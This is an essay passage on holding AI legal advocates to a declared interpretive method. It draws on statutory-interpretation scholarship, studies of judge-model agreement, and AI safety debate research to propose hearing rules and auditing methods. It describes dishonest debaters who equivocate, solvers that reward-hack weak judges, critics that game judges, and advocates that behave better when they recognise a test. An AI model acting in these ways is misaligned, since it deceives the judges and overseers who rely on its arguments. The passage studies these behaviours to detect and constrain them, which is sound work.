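Lawyers adapted as well. Gluck found 87 briefs from 2007 and 2008 that cited the framework as controlling. Many had three sections to match the three steps, and many argued that the lower court had misapplied the steps, often as grounds for reversal. So human advocates can argue within a fixed method when the court expects it, and they will point out errors in how it was applied when that helps their client.

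The counts measure only which sources the court used, not whether the judges read the text evenhandedly once they could no longer use the others. The share of cases that reached legislative history also fell from 24% in the first period to 6% in the second, while the wording of the test stayed the same. The later cases may have been easier, or the judges may have become quicker to call a text clear. A threshold that relies on the word "clear" can't rule out the second explanation.

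In 2001, Oregon's legislature passed a statute meant to loosen the restriction on judges' use of legislative history. The Oregon Supreme Court ignored it for eight years, although litigants repeatedly asked it to apply the statute. Then, in *State v. Gaines* (2009), the court allowed judges to consult legislative history even when the text is clear, but kept the restriction on general maxims. By 2011, Gluck reports, the court was consulting legislative history in almost every case. Jack Landau, an Oregon justice, denied that *Gaines* had eviscerated the old framework.

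After *Gaines*, courts at first differed in how they handled their new freedom to consult legislative history. Some still consulted it only if the text was ambiguous, some looked only at what a party had supplied, and others used it to confirm their reading of the text. Leaving the source optional is dangerous with an AI advocate, because the advocate can check the drafting record every time and mention it only when it helps. A declaration should either bar the advocate from consulting the record unless the text is unclear, or require it to report what it finds, whichever side that favours.

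### Should a court bind itself to a method?

The US Supreme Court has no equivalent of Oregon's framework. It can consult legislative history to decide who counts as an "employee" under a statute, then refuse to consult it the next day on another question about the same word.

In *The States as Laboratories of Statutory Interpretation*, Gluck (2010) argues for announcing an interpretive method in advance and applying its rules in a consistent order. Legislators would know how courts will read what they draft, lower courts and litigants could anticipate which arguments matter, and courts would decide every case on the same principles. She concedes that judges may still disagree in hard cases but thinks the benefits in ordinary cases are worthwhile.

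Criddle and Staszewski (2014), in *Against Methodological Stare Decisis*, reply that nobody knows enough about what Congress expects of courts to settle on one method, and that its expectations have almost certainly changed over time. They want methods to change as constitutional norms and public values do. They also think the benefits of binding courts to a method are unproven. Staszewski (2015), in *The Dumbing Down of Statutory Interpretation*, accepts that a judge may now be a textualist in one case and a purposivist in another, but argues that hard cases benefit from a broad range of arguments and from judges with different perspectives. He thinks later courts should respect earlier rulings on method but need not follow them.

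Bruhl thinks federal courts already treat much of their methodology as binding, so both sides start from a mistaken premise. His strongest evidence comes from the lower courts, whose judges often write that precedent requires them to use a particular canon. In 2003, a bankruptcy court in Michigan said the canons bound it even though some might conclude that common sense required "a different, more appropriate result". The evidence from the Supreme Court is mixed, and Justice Neil Gorsuch has denied that the Court's statements about general interpretive methods fully bind later justices. *The Common Law of Interpretation* (Baldacci, 2022) falls between the two camps. Baldacci argues that norms of interpretation settle gradually, case by case, and already have a soft authority that leaves room for different approaches.

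In *When Is Legal Methodology Binding?*, Nash (2024) suggests that judges are more willing to be bound by a method if it is rule-like or adds to their courts' power or legitimacy, and less willing if it applies very broadly or raises constitutional arguments. At her 2020 confirmation hearing, Amy Coney Barrett readily discussed legislative history, which she called a matter of interpretive philosophy, but declined to give her opinion of *Chevron*, a specific doctrine with defined steps.

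The objections to binding a whole court system are much weaker against a declaration that binds only one client's advocate. The other side can declare a different method, so the judge still hears a range of arguments, and an expiry date limits how long the advocate is bound. Staszewski's concern still applies if the court imposes one method on both sides, because neither side can then make an argument that the method excludes, however good it is. The complaint that the benefits are unproven also applies to AI advocates, for whom there is even less evidence of benefit.

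Bruhl warns that even a fully binding method may not make outcomes predictable, since many canons only require a judge to give some weight to a factor. An auditor should therefore check whether the advocate used the permitted sources in the declared order, not whether the declaration predicted who would win.

### Giving language models a method

He and colleagues measured how much more five judge models agreed with each other when given a written method. Each model answered yes or no to whether an AI's response complied with a rule, first without guidance and then with a short description of one interpretive strategy. Each of the 12 strategies was either a general method or a single canon adapted from *Reading Law*.

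The "narrow" instruction, modelled on textualism, told the models to apply the ordinary dictionary meaning of the words without guessing at the intention behind them. The "broad" instruction, modelled on purposivism, told them to consider what a reasonable designer of the rule would have wanted it to achieve, and depart from the literal text if that served the goal better.

The study measured disagreement by entropy. If a share *p* of the models answers yes, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). It is 0 when all five agree, about 0.72 when they split four to one, and about 0.97 when they split three to two. Averaged over all the conversations, disagreement on the five rules was:

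| The response must... | No method | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| minimise unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| recognise a right to equality and fair treatment | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| show flexibility and clearly prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

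The narrow instruction lowered disagreement on all five rules, though barely on those about equality and caution. The broad instruction lowered it on four and slightly raised it on the rule about human control. Average disagreement fell from 0.67 to 0.58 with the narrow instruction and to 0.59 with the broad one. The improvement was modest, and models given the same description of a method still disagreed often.

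On four of the five rules, a single canon produced the lowest disagreement, and on the fifth a canon tied with the broad instruction. On the equality rule, for example, the canon that an explicit list excludes whatever it doesn't mention brought disagreement down to 0.55, while the narrow instruction left it at 0.79. But no canon was best on every rule, even though the canon that gives every word some effect lowered disagreement on all five. The canon against stretching a rule to cases it doesn't address cut disagreement from 0.59 to 0.41 on the rule about assumptions, but raised it from 0.64 to 0.67 on the rule about human control. An advocate should therefore choose its canons to suit the particular law.

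A canon could make models agree without making them more accurate, by pushing them all towards the same answer whatever the conversation contained. The models also received one strategy at a time, so the study did not test a full declaration with ranked sources, precedents and exceptions.

Drafting for agreement alone can change a rule's meaning. In another of the study's experiments, a language model rewrote rules so that a judge model would reach the same answer under all 12 strategies. The best revisions brought disagreement close to zero, and most of the human annotators thought they kept the original meaning. But one rewriting method turned a rule about minimising long-term risks for humanity into a demand for an original song or rhyme that promotes positive behaviour. Testing a draft declaration on several models makes sense, but a person should then check that it still describes the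 intended method.

### A declaration for the charter advocate

The following declaration is invented, like the charter. The administrator's advocate records it before seeing any case file, and it covers every dispute about the sentence "Every order shall be published before it takes effect".

> 1. Sources. The advocate uses three sources, in this order: (a) the text, meaning the sentence, the rest of the charter and the dictionary edition the court has named; (b) the minutes of the assembly that adopted the charter; (c) the purpose stated in paragraph 4. It uses no other source except the precedents in paragraph 5, so it does not rely on the administrator's past practice or on how convenient a result would be.
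> 2. Threshold. The advocate opens the minutes only if the text is unclear. The court gives five named models the text, the canons in paragraph 3 and a neutral description of what happened, without revealing who the client is. The text is clear if at least four of them give the same answer to whether the order was published. The judge may overrule them. The advocate turns to purpose only if it has opened the minutes and they contain no statement about what counts as publishing.
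> 3. Canons. A word has the same meaning throughout the charter. Words have their ordinary meaning. Readers add no requirement that the text does not state or reasonably imply. If these canons conflict, the one listed earlier prevails. The advocate uses no other canon and claims no deference for the administrator's own reading.
> 4. Purpose. The sentence exists so that people know which orders bind them before those orders take effect. The advocate does not argue from any broader or narrower purpose.
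> 5. Precedent. The advocate follows the charter court's decisions on this sentence, including the court's reasons, even if the text supports a different result. A later decision prevails over an earlier one.
> 6. Exceptions. The advocate may depart from the text if the charter contains an obvious clerical error, or if nobody could have complied, for example because a flood had closed every place of publication. It must name the exception and prove the facts. There are no other exceptions.
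> 7. Weak cases. If the method favours the other side, the advocate presents the best reading the method allows and estimates the chance that the judge will accept it. It may dispute any fact. It may argue in the alternative, but only from sources that are open.
> 8. Changes. This version expires after two years. A new version applies only to disputes that begin after the advocate records it, and every old version stays on file.

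Suppose no earlier decision exists, at least four models answer that the order in Case 1 was not published and the order in Case 2 was, and the judge leaves those answers in place. The text is then clear in both cases, so the minutes and the purpose are not consulted.

| Argument for the administrator | Case | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected knew about the order, so publishing it would have achieved nothing. | 1 | No, it relies on purpose. |
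| The words permit a reading that covers delivery, and that reading serves the charter's aims better. | 1 | No, the declaration leaves out the canon that favours such readings. |
| The assembly's minutes show that its members thought delivery was enough. | 1 | No, the minutes are closed. |
| "Publish" can mean making something known to the people concerned. | 1 | Yes, with an honest estimate of its chances. |
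| A clerk also pinned the order to the door of the town hall. | 1 | Yes, it is a claim about the facts. |
| The order appeared in the register, which is what publishing ordinarily means. | 2 | Yes. |
| The charter does not require anybody to read the register. | 2 | Yes, the canon against adding requirements supports it. |
| A register gives everyone legal certainty, which is the point of publication. | 2 | No, it relies on purpose, and not even the declared one. |

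In Case 1, the advocate will probably lose unless it can prove the clerk's story. In Case 2, it doesn't need the argument about legal certainty, since the text already favours the administrator. That argument still departs from the declared method, and an auditor should record it even though it probably didn't affect the result.

An earlier decision could reverse both outcomes. If the charter court had held that delivery by hand counts as publication because what matters is that people know about an order, the advocate would have to follow that decision and its reasoning, and would probably win Case 1 and lose Case 2. If the declaration left out the words "including the reasons the court gave", the advocate could cite the decision in Case 1 and go back to the dictionary in Case 2.

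Even with this declaration, whoever checks the transcripts against it will have to judge some borderline arguments. In Case 1, the advocate might say that the order was public because everyone it concerned had a copy. That could be a claim about what "published" ordinarily means, which the declaration allows, or an argument from purpose that doesn't use the word "purpose".

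## Holding an advocate to its declaration during the argument

An advocate that has declared textualism can still argue, in Case 1, that the order was public because everyone it concerned had a copy. If the challenger replies that nobody else could get hold of it, the advocate can say that "public" only meant that the people concerned knew. If the challenger replies that telling a few people isn't publishing, the advocate can insist that making an order public is what publishing means. Each reply sounds fine because the meaning of "public" changes from one reply to the next. A team at OpenAI encountered the same tactic in 2019 when it tested debate with human debaters, and an opponent can use the team's remedy to hold an advocate to its declared method.

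### How debaters escaped their own words

In the experiments, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*, people stood in for AI systems. One debater honestly defended the right answer to a tricky physics question and another defended a worse answer. A judge who didn't know the subject had at most ten minutes to read the debate and choose an answer. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time.

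At first the debaters wrote free text, and the dishonest one could often avoid answering questions. In a debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice had frozen unevenly. The other debater claimed not to understand and asked a new question. The team then tried stricter formats, in which debaters split an argument into short claims and spent the next round on one of them.

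The stricter formats exposed a problem with ambiguity. A debater can argue that X is true and that X implies Y, when X is true only in one sense and implies Y only in another. One debater argued that when air escapes from the iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the remaining ice, its displacement does increase, but the total amount of displaced water need not. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill over, but the displacement doesn't change. When a step was challenged, the debater used the meaning under which that step held.

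The team considered precommitment, but debaters who had committed to a claim could often still choose how to interpret it. The judge couldn't simply rule against ambiguous debaters either, because debaters had only 250 characters for a whole argument and the honest ones were ambiguous too.

A declaration has the same weakness as other precommitments. The advocate can leave it unclear whether a borderline argument is about usage or purpose, then decide which it was after the challenger has attacked it.

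### Questioning an earlier copy

The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater picks something the opponent wrote earlier and asks a question about it in up to 200 characters. The question goes to a copy of the opponent from just after it wrote the passage, so the copy answers without knowing what has happened since. The questioner can then show the answer to the judge.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. There are eight primes up to 20, but the dishonest debater claims there are nine. The debate narrows to a claim that five of them are no larger than 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7), and then to a claim that two primes lie "between 5 and 10". If that interval includes 5, it does contain two primes, but the debater has counted 5 twice, because it also belongs to the interval below. If the interval starts after 5, 7 is the only prime in it.

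The dishonest debater would like to leave the meaning of "between" open until the honest one has attacked either the count or the addition. In the example, the copy has to choose and answers that "between" means greater than 5 and at most 10, so the honest debater attacks the count. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition.

A dishonest debater can let its copies contradict each other, but then the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. It can also refuse to answer directly. Barnes and colleagues hoped the opponent could then rephrase the question or quote the evasion, since a debater that won't say whether a claim is true shouldn't be allowed to rely on it. They found the mechanism promising in several practical examples, though they thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it. Those examples are encouraging but much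 weaker evidence than a controlled trial.

Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team devised substitutes. One, which the team had not tested, gives each debater a partner who leaves the room. If a debater seems to have changed position, their partner returns, reads the debate only up to the disputed passage and answers the same question. The challenger's partner then reads everything and guesses which answer came from the person who hadn't seen the later rounds. A correct guess suggests that those rounds influenced the other answer. With a language model, the operator can instead save the conversation at each stage and reopen it.

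### What PSPACE and NEXP mean here

Barnes and colleagues also proved that cross-examination lets debate settle a larger class of problems, at least with ideal debaters. In the theory, the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning its work grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. According to Geoffrey Irving, a member of the team, ordinary debate lets such a judge settle problems in the class PSPACE, and cross-examination extends this to NEXP.

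PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. NEXP contains problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, so the proof may be far too long for anyone to read.

Suppose a debater lies about the result of a computation with 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The honest debater can ask for the state of the computation at the halfway point, attack whichever half contains the error, and repeat. After 100 halvings only one step remains, and the judge can check it. But this requires a precise description of each state. If the states are too big to fit in the transcript, the dishonest debater can describe them vaguely and change the details later.

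Cross-examination takes away that freedom. A copy of the debater from the start of the debate can report any single digit of any state. The copy doesn't know which digits will matter, so its answers work like entries in a document the debater wrote before the argument began.

The proof assumes that the judge can reliably check one small step, that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and that each debater knows how the other would answer. Real debaters fall short of this. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong, though neither can find the error. They concluded that with such debaters, a judge can essentially trust only claims that the debaters have enough computing power to verify themselves.

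The charter dispute is about one sentence, so the larger class of problems hardly matters. The challenger needs only the simpler property that an early answer can't depend on what comes later.

### The charter advocate under cross-examination

In an invented exchange in Case 1, the sample declaration binds the administrator's advocate, and the text is clear enough that the advocate may not use the minutes or the purpose. The advocate opens by claiming that the order was public before it took effect and that making an order public is publishing it. Before revealing which claim it will attack, the challenger asks a copy of the advocate saved just after that opening whether "public" means that anyone could get the order or that the people it concerned knew about it.

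The copy shows that the people it concerned knew about it, so the challenger accepts the first claim and attacks the second, because most speakers wouldn't say that delivering a copy is publishing it. The administrator's advocate responds that telling those people achieves everything publication is for. This argument from purpose departs from the advocate's declared method, and the challenger objects. The advocate can go back to arguing that "publish" sometimes covers delivery, but it can no longer argue from purpose.

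If the copy had answered that anyone could get the order, the challenger would have attacked the first claim, because the administrator gave copies of the order only to the people affected. If the advocate had then switched to the narrower meaning, the challenger could have shown the judge both answers.

The challenger could also ask the advocate directly whether it is relying on what "publish" ordinarily means or on what publication is for. This may be the better question for a borderline argument, because the advocate has to classify the argument before anyone has said whether they object.

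Barnes and colleagues let a debater ask the same question roughly ten times and choose which answer to show. This favors the challenger too much, because a model's answers may vary by chance and one stray answer would look like a contradiction. The judge should see every answer. Cross-examination also can't catch an advocate that stretches the ordinary meaning in the same way throughout.

### Contested readings may have no right answer

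The physics team looked for questions with one clearly right answer. Several promising ones caused trouble because the team found a reasonable case for a different answer while preparing the dishonest side. This is common in law, as in the split appeals in Suttle and Lillis's trial.

The physics judges were told to assume that exactly one debater was honest, so good evidence of a lie settled the debate. In a charter dispute, both advocates may be sincere, or neither. The administrator's advocate could equivocate in Case 2 even though the register entry makes its reading the better one. If it is caught, it should lose that argument but not the case. The physics judges could also accept any claim both debaters agreed on. But two advocates may agree on a reading because it suits both clients, and the charter binds other people too.

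Some debate researchers avoid contested values. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a company might argue that a system trained by debate is safe to use. It covers conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and excludes those that involve value judgements.

Debate is better suited to deciding whether an advocate departed from its declaration than whether its reading is correct, because the judge can decide the first question without settling what "publish" means. The judge should therefore rule on objections about method separately from the merits. Some of these rulings will still be close, but they depend on the advocate's own recorded declaration.

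### Models that change their votes

Enforcement is easier if the model can keep to a method when someone argues against it. Coan and Surden, in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2025), tried something close to this with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The two law professors asked each model to write opinions as a US Supreme Court justice on abortion and on race in university admissions. They varied the instructions about method, including one for living constitutionalism, which lets the constitution's meaning develop over time. Both models gave the same answers:

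| Instruction | Are all bans on elective abortion before viability unconstitutional? | Should the Court overrule precedent and bar race as a factor in admissions? |
|---|---|---|
| No method | Yes | No |
| Liberal living constitutionalism | Yes | No |
| Originalism, short description | No | Yes |
| Originalism, long description | Yes | Yes |

When told briefly to be originalist, both models reversed both votes. The long description treated the original meaning as settled only if at least 75% of the public at the time would have recognised it. Otherwise the model could consider precedent, moral reasoning and other factors. Under this description the abortion vote returned to "yes", although the label was still "originalism". The result for admissions is uncertain, because Coan and Surden's table records a vote to overrule, but according to their discussion the models followed precedent on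 both questions.

Coan and Surden report a fairly strong academic consensus that affirmative action is consistent with the original meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment, yet both models voted against it as originalists. One possible explanation they offer is that the models had learned to associate originalism with political conservatism. An advocate that declares only "originalism" might likewise argue the way originalists usually vote, which is another reason to write out the sources and thresholds in the declaration.

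Coan and Surden then presented standard counterarguments and asked for a new decision. The models reversed themselves in all eight cases. The professors answered the living-constitutionalist vote on abortion, for instance, by arguing that the right was not deeply rooted in American history. A model committed to that method could have replied that history doesn't settle the matter, but this one changed its vote.

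Coan and Surden call this an illustration rather than a robust experiment. Asking a model to rewrite its decision also invites it to change its mind. The models were playing judges, with no client to defend. An advocate instructed to win would probably keep its conclusion and change its method.

The result shouldn't be taken as a measure of what an advocate would do now, because GPT-4 (2023) and Claude 3 Opus (2024) are much weaker than current models. Suttle and Lillis's trial is from 2026, but it didn't test whether a model keeps to a method. A more useful test would give a current model a full declaration and then two sets of counterarguments, one that the declared method allows and one that it excludes. A model that keeps to its method could change its answer in response to the first set but not the second.

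### Committing before the challenge

Some recent debate protocols require one side to commit to a position on every step of an argument before it learns which step the debate will focus on. This requirement is partly a response to the hidden errors that Barnes and Christiano described.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which a prover splits its claim into sub-claims and an estimator assigns each a probability. The prover then picks one sub-claim and says whether the estimator's figure is too high or too low. Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false but neither side knows which. The estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. The prover can't find a figure that is badly wrong, so it receives very little reward, and its argument fails even though nobody has located the error.

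This protocol also rejects some sound arguments. An honest prover is sure of winning only if small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims have small effects on the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention legal arguments as an example that should meet this condition, because they combine many pieces of uncertain evidence. That seems right for a historical argument about the meaning of "publish" that draws on many documents. A textual argument is more often a chain in which every step must hold, so it meets the condition comfortably only if it is short.

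Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, instead make the side that proposes the argument commit to whether each sub-claim is true. Its opponent then either challenges one sub-claim or objects that the whole argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose an originalist advocate says that most of 99 old documents use "publish" to cover delivery by hand, and marks 66 of them as examples. If the claim about the majority is false, at most 49 documents use the word that way, so at least 17 of the 66 are wrong. A challenger who checks one at random has about a one in four chance of finding a mistake, and ten such checks would find at least one about 95% of the time. If the advocate marks only 50 documents, a single mistake could reverse the majority, and the challenger might have to check all 50 to find it, so the challenger can object to the argument's sensitivity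 instead.

Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ, which is about 4 in the first version of the example and 50 in the second. If the debate goes through d levels of sub-claims, an honest challenger catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64 for a single run, so the protocol repeats the debate many times. Checking everything would still be far more work, because three levels with 99 sub-claims per claim have 970,299 items at the bottom. Li and colleagues also prove that honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, a stronger guarantee than the earlier protocol offered. But their proof represents human judgement as a fixed yes or no answer to every question, which poorly describes a contested reading.

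Training real models this way is harder. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long passages and found that the incentives did not produce truthful play. The agents exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative strategies. Guan and Hou argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. But their model had only about a billion parameters, and even without training it sometimes failed to state a valid probability, so their result is weak evidence of what a current model would do.

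A simpler protocol worked better with a larger model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems for a weaker judge, with a critic arguing against each solution. The solver had to commit to its answer before it saw the critique. Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% before falling. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up much better. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

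However, the critic had an advantage because it could tailor its attack to a finished answer. In early runs with no word limit, it won almost every time, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, describe critiques full of bold type and capital letters that demanded a verdict against the solver. An advocate that wins by alleging departures from the declared method may learn to write this way, so objections need limits too. The judge must also be capable enough to use the objections. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate worked better than a single AI adviser only when the weak judge was above a certain level of capability.

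### Rules for a hearing

The rules proposed below adapt the objections, concessions and replays that Barnes and colleagues used in their physics debates. The numbers in the rules are only starting points.

> A clerk records both declarations before the hearing. After every submission, the clerk saves the advocate's model version, instructions, notes and conversation so that the other side can question that copy later. An advocate numbers its claims, names the paragraph of its declaration that allows each one, and submits them all before the other side says which it will contest. Each side may put five questions to saved copies of its opponent. The clerk asks each question five times and logs every answer. An opponent that objects quotes the disputed passage, names the paragraph of the declaration and explains the departure in at most 100 words, all before making its next submission. The advocate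 concedes or contests the objection. If it concedes, it withdraws the argument or rebuilds it from sources the declaration allows. If it contests, it has 100 words and speaks last. The judge decides whether the declaration allows the argument before considering how strong the argument is. If the declaration doesn't allow it, the judge disregards only that argument. If the judge can't tell, the argument stays and the clerk marks it as disputed. The log keeps the argument in every case. A side that has lost three objections may raise no more in that dispute. Nobody may change a declaration during a dispute, but if it has a gap, the judge may order a clarification under the procedure below.

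Rule 5 lets the side accused of a departure speak last because the accuser has already had the advantage of seeing a finished argument. Some experimental evidence supports this. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge further, the solver exploited it faster, but letting the solver answer the critique made up for that.

Rule 7 is necessary because an advocate that expects to lose has little reason to hold back. Barnes and colleagues noticed that a debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from any objection with a better than 10% chance of success. Barnes and Christiano later deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next topic, since a dishonest debater could otherwise ask for the same one forever.

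The clarifications in rule 8 are the easiest part to abuse. Suppose the dictionary the court named gives two meanings of "publish", one that covers delivery by hand and one that doesn't, and the declaration doesn't say which one prevails. If the administrator's advocate fills this gap during Case 1, it will choose the meaning that covers delivery. The clerk should instead start a fresh instance of the advocate that has the declaration but not the case file, and ask it for a general rule about dictionaries with several meanings. It might answer that the first meaning listed prevails.

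The hearing then restarts from the first submission that the clarification affects, so the challenger can change its argument. Barnes and colleagues used a similar replay for human debaters, but relied on good faith to stop a losing debater from restarting repeatedly. An advocate instructed to win can't be expected to show that restraint, so each side should get one restart. The clarification applies for the rest of the dispute, and the advocate adds it to the next version of its declaration.

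## Assembling the cases and recording how each was argued

An auditor can tell from the log of one hearing whether an advocate kept to its declared method in that dispute. An audit needs logs from many disputes, including many where the declared method helps the client. The audit's result can depend on how the auditor picks the disputes and how carefully someone reads the arguments in them.

### Testing decisions that nobody can verify

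Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for mistakes on questions whose answers people can't check. They used rules of the form P ⇒ Q, meaning that if the questions are related by P, the right answers must be related by Q, whatever those answers are. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the forecasts break the rule, at least one is wrong, though the rule doesn't show which.

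In one of their tests, GPT-3.5-turbo decided bail from the criminal records of 1,560 suspects and from ten altered copies of each record, some clearly worse and some clearly better. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. We can tell this is a mistake without knowing who deserved bail. The model is long out of date, so the design of the test matters more than the 5% figure.

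When two cases raise the same interpretive question and differ only in whom the answer helps, an AI advocate must use the same method in both. If it argues from purpose in one and from the wording in the other, at least one argument departs from any declaration that treats the cases alike. The declaration also shows which argument departs from it, and the bail test had no equivalent way to show this.

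Fluri and colleagues also found up to nine times more failures in a strong chess program when they searched for positions it misjudged than when they sampled positions at random. They also tested a model that predicts human rights violations. Rewording a random fact of the case rarely changed the model's prediction, but rewording the fact that most influenced it flipped half of the predictions of no violation. An auditor should therefore include cases that put unusual pressure on the advocate, but shouldn't use them to estimate how often it departs from its declared method in general.

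The auditor should also vary the kind of test, because an advocate trained to pass one kind may do no better on others. When the team prompted GPT-4 to answer a question and its negation consistently, serious violations of that rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but serious violations between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

### Where the cases come from

The advocate's docket, meaning every case it has argued, can understate how readily it abandons its declared method, because the client decides which disputes to fight. Suppose 100 disputes about publication reach the administrator in two years, and the declared method hurts the administrator in half of them. The administrator settles 40 of those 50, so the advocate argues the other 60 disputes. If it departs from its method in one of the 50 cases where the method doesn't hurt the administrator and five of the ten where it does, its overall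 departure rate is only 10%, even though it abandoned the method in half of the argued cases where the method hurt.

The auditor can count hard and easy cases separately, but the ten hard cases that the client chose to fight may not be typical. The client may have fought those with a good factual defence, such as that a clerk had pinned the order to the town hall door, so the advocate had no need to depart from its declared method. The docket would then make the advocate look more faithful than it would have been in the 40 settled cases. Or the client may have fought those that came before a judge who likes arguments from purpose, which would make the advocate look less faithful. An advocate that advises on settlements can shape its own record in the same way. Challengers also affect the docket, because they decide whether to sue.

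An auditor who picks cases by hand adds another layer of choice, which was one weakness of the six cases Yeatman and Dynar selected. Random sampling removes that layer and saves a lot of work, but the sample will still reflect any skew in the docket. Koref, Held and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*, drew Czech supreme court decisions at random within groups defined by period, area of law and type of case. Coding just over 450 decisions still took them more than 1,000 hours, including pilots. Grouping cases by difficulty would also let an auditor draw as many hard cases as easy ones when hard cases are rare.

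It would be better to sample from all the disputes that reached the administrator, including the settled ones. An operator can have the AI advocate argue 40 settled cases before a mock judge, which a human lawyer would not have time to do. The administrator would have to hand over its settlement files, which it may resist.

The auditor can also construct reversed pairs, which are unaffected by anyone's litigation strategy and allow control over every fact. However, they are artificial, and an advocate that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so they should look like the client's ordinary files. Sampled disputes are better for estimating how often the advocate departs from its declared method in practice, while reversed pairs are better for testing whether its client's interest is the reason.

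### Reversing a case

The two charter cases are only a loosely reversed pair, because the orders also reached people in different ways. An advocate could rely on the text in both cases without contradiction, arguing in Case 1 that "publish" covers handing out copies and in Case 2 that it covers entry in a register.

A tighter pair keeps the facts about publication the same in both versions. Suppose the order in Case 1 closes the harbour for a week and promises compensation to captains who lose money by staying in port. The administrator's staff hand a copy to every captain but never publish the order. In the original version, a captain sails anyway, the administrator fines her, and she replies that the order never took effect. In the reversed version, a captain stays in port and claims the compensation, so the administrator now gains if the order never took effect. An advocate for the administrator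 who applies textualism consistently loses the original version and wins the reversed one.

This pair can expose a biased advocate even if it argues only from the text. In the original version, it may argue that "publish" can mean making something known to the people concerned. In the reversed version, that reading would cost the administrator money, so the advocate will prefer to argue that handing out copies isn't publishing. The sample declaration allows both arguments but requires an honest estimate when the method favours the other side. If the auditor asks for an estimate in both versions, the two should add up to about 100%, because the readings are opposite answers to one question. An advocate that gives the first reading a 60% chance and the second a 90% chance has overstated at least one of them. Fluri and colleagues ran the same check on forecasts of an event and its negation.

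The auditor must then check that the beneficiary is the only relevant difference between the two files. A difference is relevant if the declaration would let an argument rest on it, so the auditor lists every difference and compares each with the declaration. In the harbour pair, one captain disobeyed the order and the other relied on it. Some lawyers would say that an administrator may not disown an order that people obeyed. The sample declaration contains no such exception, so the difference doesn't matter here. If the declaration did protect people who relied on an order, the auditor would need another pair.

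This is easy to get wrong. Suppose the reversed version had involved an order that only granted a benefit. The declared purpose of the charter's sentence is to let people know which orders bind them, and an order that only grants a benefit doesn't bind its recipients. An advocate allowed to argue from purpose would then have a good reason to treat the two orders differently. As a last check, someone who doesn't know what the pair is for can read each file and say which answer the declared method supports. If the answers differ, the auditor should discard the pair.

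Legally irrelevant details can affect a model's answers. *Generative Misinterpretation* reports a test in which GPT-4 models had to say which of two divorce filings ended a marriage under a prenuptial agreement. Swapping the spouses' names raised the rate at which the models avoided a direct answer from about 50% to about 80%. The auditor should therefore use the same names in both versions, or rotate them across runs.

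A simpler way to reverse a case is to give the same file and declaration to a fresh instance and tell it to argue for the captain, which leaves the facts unchanged. But this tests how the model behaves for a client it doesn't normally have, and an advocate that has only ever worked for the administrator might detect the switch. Pairs should also come from several provisions, because a model may not lean the same way on every rule, as He and colleagues found.

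### Coding the arguments

Coding turns each argument into an entry that the auditor can count. A coder records which sources the argument relied on, what the declared method favoured on that question, and whether the argument departed from the declaration. For the harbour pair, some of the entries might look like this:

| Argument | Source | Answer the method favours | Departure? | Answer the administrator wants (added last) |
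|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every captain had a copy, so publishing the order would have achieved nothing. | Purpose | Not in effect | Yes | In effect |
| "Publish" can mean making something known to the people concerned. | Text | Not in effect | No | In effect |
| Handing out copies is not what people call publishing. | Text | Not in effect | No | Not in effect |
| Only publication makes the law certain for everyone. | Purpose | Not in effect | Yes | Not in effect |

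The clerk adds the last column after the coders have finished, because coders shouldn't know which side the advocate was on. A coder who suspects the administrator of opportunism will find it in borderline passages. If the administrator always defends its orders, removing names won't hide the client, because the conclusion reveals it. Reversed pairs prevent this because the administrator sometimes wants an order upheld and sometimes wants it overturned.

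It also helps to divide the work between coders. One reads the declaration and a neutral description of the facts, and decides what the method favours before seeing any argument. Another reads only the passages of argument and records their sources.

Koref and colleagues suggest two further rules. They coded only reasoning that the court adopted. Without a similar rule, an advocate that mentions the purpose of publication to rebut an opponent would seem to rely on it. They also found that counting arguments can mislead, because one decisive principle may outweigh a dozen passing references to the text. So the coder should note how much of the conclusion rests on each argument.

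### How often coders agree

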